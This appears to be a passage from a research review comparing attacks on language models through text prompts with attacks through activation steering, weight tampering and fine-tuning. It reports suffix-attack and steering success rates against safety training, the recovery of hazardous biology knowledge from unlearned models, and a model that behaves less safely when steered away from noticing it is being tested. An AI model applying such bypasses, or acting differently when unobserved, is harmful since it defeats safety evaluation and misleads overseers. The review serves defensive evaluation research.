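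In Llama 2 7B, feature training removed the same trojans better than embedding training on one dataset and worse on another. Under some settings, every method, including training with random changes, made a trojan more entrenched. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison with text attacks. They turned three language models into classifiers and tested them with harmful suffixes, extra tokens at the end of the text. One attack, GCG, uses gradients to search for a suffix, and the other tries random ones. One of the training methods, R2D2, trains on real adversarial tokens.

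The table shows the results for film reviews. Before any defence, GCG succeeded at least 97% of the time, and accuracy was 98% for Llama, 100% for Qwen and 97% for Pythia.

| Model | What training attacks | Accuracy | GCG success | Random suffix success | Trillion operations per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tokens (R2D2) | 100% | 58% | 8% | 3,750 |
| | Embeddings | 98% | 8% | 1% | 185 |
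| | Inner layer | 95% | 2% | 0% | 167 |
| | Inner layer, low-rank | 98% | 15% | 5% | 140 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Tokens (R2D2) | 96% | 35% | 7% | 331 |
| | Embeddings | 97% | 35% | 3% | 76 |
| | Inner layer | 95% | 10% | 6% | 66 |
| | Inner layer, low-rank | 98% | 26% | 38% | 39 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Tokens (R2D2) | 100% | 19% | 5% | 162 |
| | Embeddings | 98% | 19% | 4% | 32 |
| | Inner layer | 96% | 14% | 1% | 29 |
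| | Inner layer, low-rank | 94% | 33% | 14% | 20 |

Standard latent training resisted both attacks better than token training did in all three models, and each step needed only 1/22 to 1/5 of the computation. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews was one to five points lower in every case. He et al. note that R2D2 might improve with more training, which would take more computation. The embedding method updated less than 1% of the model's parameters, whereas latent training updated all of them, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the layer.

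He and colleagues developed the low-rank version, which leaves the original model unchanged and learns a small correction that can alter the activations in only a few directions. The correction has to cover enough of the text, because attention in later layers also uses the earlier positions that the attack has changed. On Pythia, GCG succeeded 61% of the time when the correction applied only to the last token, and 26% when it applied to the last 20 tokens.

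The inner attack accounts for much of the computation in latent training, so He and colleagues run it on a smaller copy of the model. They remove the 25% of MLP neurons that matter least to the loss, find a harmful change to the smaller model's activations, and train the full model on that change. This cut the computation on Pythia by about a fifth and raised the GCG attack's success rate from 26% to 33%. Removing half the neurons raised it to 89%, and removing a random 25% raised it to 95%. As with random noise in image classifiers, training on internal changes that don't harm the real network does little to make it robust.

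The low-rank version needs 29.6% less computation on average than standard latent training, but it protects all three models less well, especially Qwen against random suffixes. These results are for classifiers, and He and colleagues leave open-ended text generation for future work.

### Does defending impossible states do harm?

Latent training and relaxations both make a network handle internal values that no input can produce. Critics can object that this wastes capacity or distorts the network's normal behaviour. The usual reply is that covering too many values is safer than covering too few.

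The reply is correct for certifying a finished network. Including unreachable values can make certification fail when it should succeed, but it can't produce a false certificate. Training is different because each extra state adds a constraint on the weights.

The two-feature network shows the conflict. Suppose a trainer uses separate intervals for the two features and requires class A all the way to (1, 1). The features there sum to 2, so the threshold has to rise from 1.5 to 2. If real inputs near x = 1.7 belong to class B, the network now misclassifies them, because their features sum to only 1.7. A more flexible back part could classify both the impossible state and the real inputs correctly by outputting B whenever either feature exceeds 1.5. So the harm depends on whether the network has enough capacity to distinguish the impossible state from the real inputs.

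The experiments give the objection some support. Plain intervals include more impossible combinations than COLT's regions, and at the smaller pixel change their accuracy was 22 points lower than COLT's. Latent training lowered accuracy by about two points on Restricted ImageNet, and by one to five points on film reviews compared with no defence.

But some of this accuracy loss is unrelated to unreachable values. Ordinary adversarial training uses only real images, and it reduced Kumari and colleagues' CIFAR-10 accuracy from 95.01% to 87.25%. Adding feature attacks then raised accuracy slightly. In Casper and colleagues' image experiment, feature training also gave better trade-offs with ordinary accuracy than pixel training. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that training on unreachable values generally lowers accuracy.

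One weakness of the reply is that latent training may not cover the states that matter. In the steering tests, steering still succeeded against the latent-trained Llama model 91% of the time. This shows that training against some internal changes leaves a model vulnerable to others, though it isn't evidence that the model defends poorly against text inputs.

None of these experiments separates the effect of unreachable values from the effect of larger or better-chosen changes. A direct test would train two copies of a network on feature changes of the same size at the same layer, and restrict one copy to changes that some allowed input produces. If the unrestricted copy were equally robust to input attacks but less accurate on ordinary inputs, the unreachable values would be the cause of the lower accuracy. Training the restricted copy would take much more computation, because it would require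 searching through inputs, which latent training was meant to avoid.

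## What success on internal values says about attacks through the input

The Llama model with latent adversarial training resisted a simple text attack but not steering. This is a serious weakness if the attacker can edit the model's activations. If the attacker can only enter text, it may not be a weakness at all, because there may be no input that produces the steered activations.

### Who can write to the internal values

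Someone who uses a model through a website controls only the input. If their attack relies on a feature value h*, they need an input that produces h*, or another input that causes the same output. An attacker who can write h* directly into the running network doesn't need such an input, so their attack succeeds if g(h*) is the output they want, whatever the consistency gap.

The simplest case is a model whose developer publishes the weights. Anyone who downloads them can retrain the model or steer its activations, as *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* did with seven open models in 2026. Retrained copies also circulate publicly. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested one, a version of Llama 3 8B that somebody had trained to comply with any request. People who use this copy type ordinary prompts, and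 the retrained network computes all its own activations.

Developers of closed models have the same access to their own systems. According to Mishra and colleagues, Anthropic reported almost no unsafe responses from Claude 4.5 in standard safety tests. Steering against the model's awareness of being tested made unsafe behaviour more common, with a rate of 8% in one trial. Users can't apply that steering vector, but they can hold conversations that don't look like tests, so the result is a reason to search for inputs with the same effect.

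Clients of a remote service see only the text that comes back, so they have to trust whoever runs the model. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) considers a dishonest or compromised server that alters activations or weights, substitutes a cheaper model or changes the output. This is a research threat model, and the researchers devised the attacks they tested rather than taking them from a reported break-in.

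Their defence is essentially a consistency check. The server first sends a short cryptographic tag that fixes the activations it claims to have computed. The client then picks some of them and checks that they follow from the layer's inputs and the published weights, within a small tolerance. Suppose the server replaces the activations at layer 5 with those of a different prompt. The new activations are reachable, because the other prompt produces them, but they fail the check at layer 5 because they don't follow from this client's prompt. Every later layer passes because it correctly processes the altered values. If the client checks ten of 40 layers, and each layer is equally likely to be among them, this edit goes undetected at least 75% of the time. In tests on a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, Baser and colleagues detected 96% of attacks, compared with 83% for a method that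 checks only the last layer's activations.

A system can also split a model between machines, so that one computes f and sends the features to another, which computes g. Baser and colleagues say their method extends to chained inference by several parties. Whoever controls the first machine can send any numbers as features. This access could greatly help a participant who wants to poison training data, because in the earlier poisoning experiments injected features did far more damage than images with normal pixel values. The receiving machine can reject some impossible features, such as negative values after a ReLU, but not all of them.

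### Testing both kinds of attack on the same models

Evaluators of closed models mostly want to know about attacks through the input, but they can't try every prompt, so the worst behaviour they find is only a lower limit on how badly the model can behave. Che and colleagues asked whether tampering, meaning direct changes to activations or weights, could give a more cautious estimate. They compare this approach to designing a building for several times its expected load.

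All their models derive from Llama 3 8B Instruct. They applied eight unlearning methods, which are meant to remove specific knowledge from a trained model, in this case biology that could help someone cause harm. They saved eight snapshots of the model during training with each method and added one published model, for a total of 65 models. They measured the remaining knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives about 25%.

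Five of their attacks changed only the prompt. Two of these used gradients to choose tokens, one searched for text that the model finds likely, one had another language model propose additions, and the last used a prompt that the researchers wrote by hand. None of the models had trained against these attacks. The other six attacks tampered with the model:

- changing the embeddings of the fixed words that introduce the questions
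- changing the activations of those words at layer 5
- removing 15% of the weights, starting with the least important
- further training on ordinary Wikipedia text ("benign" fine-tuning)
- training a small set of added weights on biology papers
- training all the weights on biology papers

Each embedding or activation attack had to use the same change for every question, because a change tailored to one question could force the right answer whether or not the model had learned it.

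The table shows the WMDP-Bio accuracy of each method's best snapshot and a score for the quality of its written answers to general questions.

| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Answer quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Gradient Difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
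| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 |

The best prompt attack recovered an average of 4.5 points across the eight unlearned models, while the best tampering attack recovered about 34. Only TAR, which trains against simulated fine-tuning, held up well, but the model it produced often failed to write fluent text.

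A single fine-tuning step on harmless biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. A gain that large is hard to explain as relearning, so most of these models had probably kept the knowledge.

### How well tampering predicted prompt attacks

Che and colleagues compared each model's gain under a tampering attack with its gain under the best of five prompt attacks. The two gains tended to rise together for embedding attacks, activation attacks, pruning (removing weights) and benign fine-tuning, with p-values near zero. A p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the gains were unrelated. Che and colleagues don't interpret theirs formally because the models aren't independent. Snapshots from the same training run resemble each other, so the evidence is closer to eight cases than to 65.

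Some of the correlation may come from how the experiment measures success. A model that has lost more knowledge has more to regain under any attack. Che and colleagues gave more weight to models with better unlearning scores, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. The eight unlearned models in the table start from similar accuracies, and the correlation between their best prompt gain and their best tampering gain is only about 0.4. With only eight models, that estimate is too uncertain to show how much of the correlation comes from the measurement.

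As a harder test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI systems, contributed a prompt attack whose details only the researchers affiliated with the institute knew. The correlations with this attack were weaker. Che and colleagues name pruning and benign fine-tuning as the attacks that still had p-values near zero. They do not name the embedding and activation attacks, which change internal values directly.

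Predictions were also weaker when the questions changed. Across the models, scores on WMDP-Bio correlated at 0.64 with scores on the institute's own test of biological capabilities. After Che and colleagues accounted for this correlation, success at tampering on WMDP-Bio was only weakly related to results on the institute's test, except for pruning and benign fine-tuning. The success of tampering may therefore help predict the success of a new attack on the same task without predicting how the model does on another task.

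The evidence for conservative estimates comes from fine-tuning, which changes weights instead of activations. Che and colleagues compared the better of two fine-tuning attacks on each model with the best prompt attack. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as well as the institute's attack on 60.

Prompts did better than tampering on two models outside this group. On the original Llama model, prompts raised accuracy by five points and tampering raised it by one. In a parallel experiment, Che and colleagues tried to get nine models to answer harmful requests. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on all of them except the retrained copy that complies with any request. Neither of the two exceptions had a suppressed ability for fine-tuning to restore, which may be why tampering added so little.

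With only nine models, Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between tampering and the five prompt attacks. They did find one with Cascade, a stronger attack by the company Haize Labs that takes several turns of conversation. However, tampering generally didn't succeed more often than Cascade, so an evaluator who treated the tampering result as an upper limit would have underestimated what prompts could do.

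Tampering attacks also slightly improved predictions based on prompt attacks. Che and colleagues used the results of three attacks to predict the worst prompt attack result for unlearning methods they had left out when fitting the formula. The best formula explained 77% of the variation with prompt attacks alone and 82% when tampering attacks were also allowed. The embedding attack appears in two of the five most accurate combinations of three attacks, and the activation attack appears in none. Tampering attacks did not consistently improve predictions of the average prompt attack result.

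The embedding and activation attacks also save evaluators computation. Each took 600 forward and 600 backward passes through the model, while the gradient-based prompt attacks took between 2,560 and 25,600 forward passes.

In *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, a talk about this work, Casper (2025) suggests that resistance to fine-tuning on a few examples could form the basis of a safety case for closed models, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. This is plausible, because if even fine-tuning can't bring out a harmful ability, prompts probably can't either. But the Cascade results show that this reasoning can fail. The experiments also contain few examples of such resistance, since hardly any of the unlearned models resisted fine-tuning, and the TAR models that did had lost much of their general ability.

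### Why the correlation doesn't need a shared internal state

The theorems on steering concern exact internal states within one model, whereas Che and colleagues compare success rates across many models. Suppose four models each give a harmful answer when a certain activation exceeds a threshold. Prompts can only set this activation to 0, 1, 2 or 3, and a steering attack sets it to 3.5.

| Model | Threshold | Does steering succeed? | Does any prompt succeed? |
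|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 2.2 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 3.2 | Yes | No |
| D | 4.0 | No | No |

No prompt produces an internal value of 3.5, yet steering and prompts have the same outcome on three of the four models, with a correlation of about 0.58. Steering is a conservative test here, because it succeeds on every model that a prompt can break. But an evaluator who knew only the correlation and that steering succeeds on model C would probably expect some prompt to succeed on it too, but no prompt does.

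The two attacks are linked in this example because the thresholds affect both. In real models, a shared cause could be that safety training hides harmful abilities without removing them, as Casper argues. A model that hides an ability badly could then be vulnerable to both prompts and tampering, even if the two produce quite different activations.

The latent-trained Llama model may be a real counterpart of model C, unless a better text attack succeeds against it.

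The theorems cover steering that adds one vector at every position. Che and colleagues' activation attack differs slightly, because it changes activations only at the words that introduce a question. It is still very unlikely to produce exactly the same state as a prompt could. Even if it did, the correlation across models would be equally strong evidence, because it is calculated only from success rates.

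### What to conclude and what to report

| Result | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Edited internal values cause the behaviour | Anyone who can make that edit can cause it | Whether any input causes it |
| A finished input causes the behaviour in the unmodified model | Anyone who can submit that input can cause it | Whether there are worse inputs |
| No prompt produces a particular internal state | Prompts can't reproduce that state exactly | Whether a prompt causes the same behaviour through another state |
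| Tampering and prompt success correlate across models | Tampering results can help decide which similar models to examine first | Whether a particular model is vulnerable to prompts |
| Fine-tuning matches or beats known prompt attacks on most models | Its success rate is a cautious estimate for similar models and attacks | Whether a stronger prompt attack exceeds it |

Mishra and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report success through prompts separately from success through internal edits. Their results for three models show differences between the two that a single number would hide.

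| Model | No attack | Text attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 55.9% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, latent-trained | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

If a benchmark kept only the highest rate for each model, the three would look almost equally unsafe. But against an attacker who can only type, the latent-trained model did far better than the other two. The first column also matters, because the Qwen model already counted as complying with more than half of the harmful requests before any attack.

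A report that lets readers draw the right conclusion would give the following separately:

1. **Access.** Which values the attacker changed, at which layer and positions, and who could make that change in the deployed system.
2. **Behaviour without an attack.** The rate of harmful or wrong outputs from the unmodified model on the same requests.
3. **Internal success.** The rate with the edit in place, measured on requests that played no part in designing it, and the effect of the edit on the model's ordinary abilities.
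4. **Input success.** The rate when the unmodified model runs on the finished inputs. If the attack chose internal values first, the report should add the consistency gap. If the search found no working input, it should describe how extensive the search was.
5. **Predictions across models.** The number of models and of independent training methods, the attacks held back for testing, the correlation, and every model on which the prompt attack did better than the internal one.
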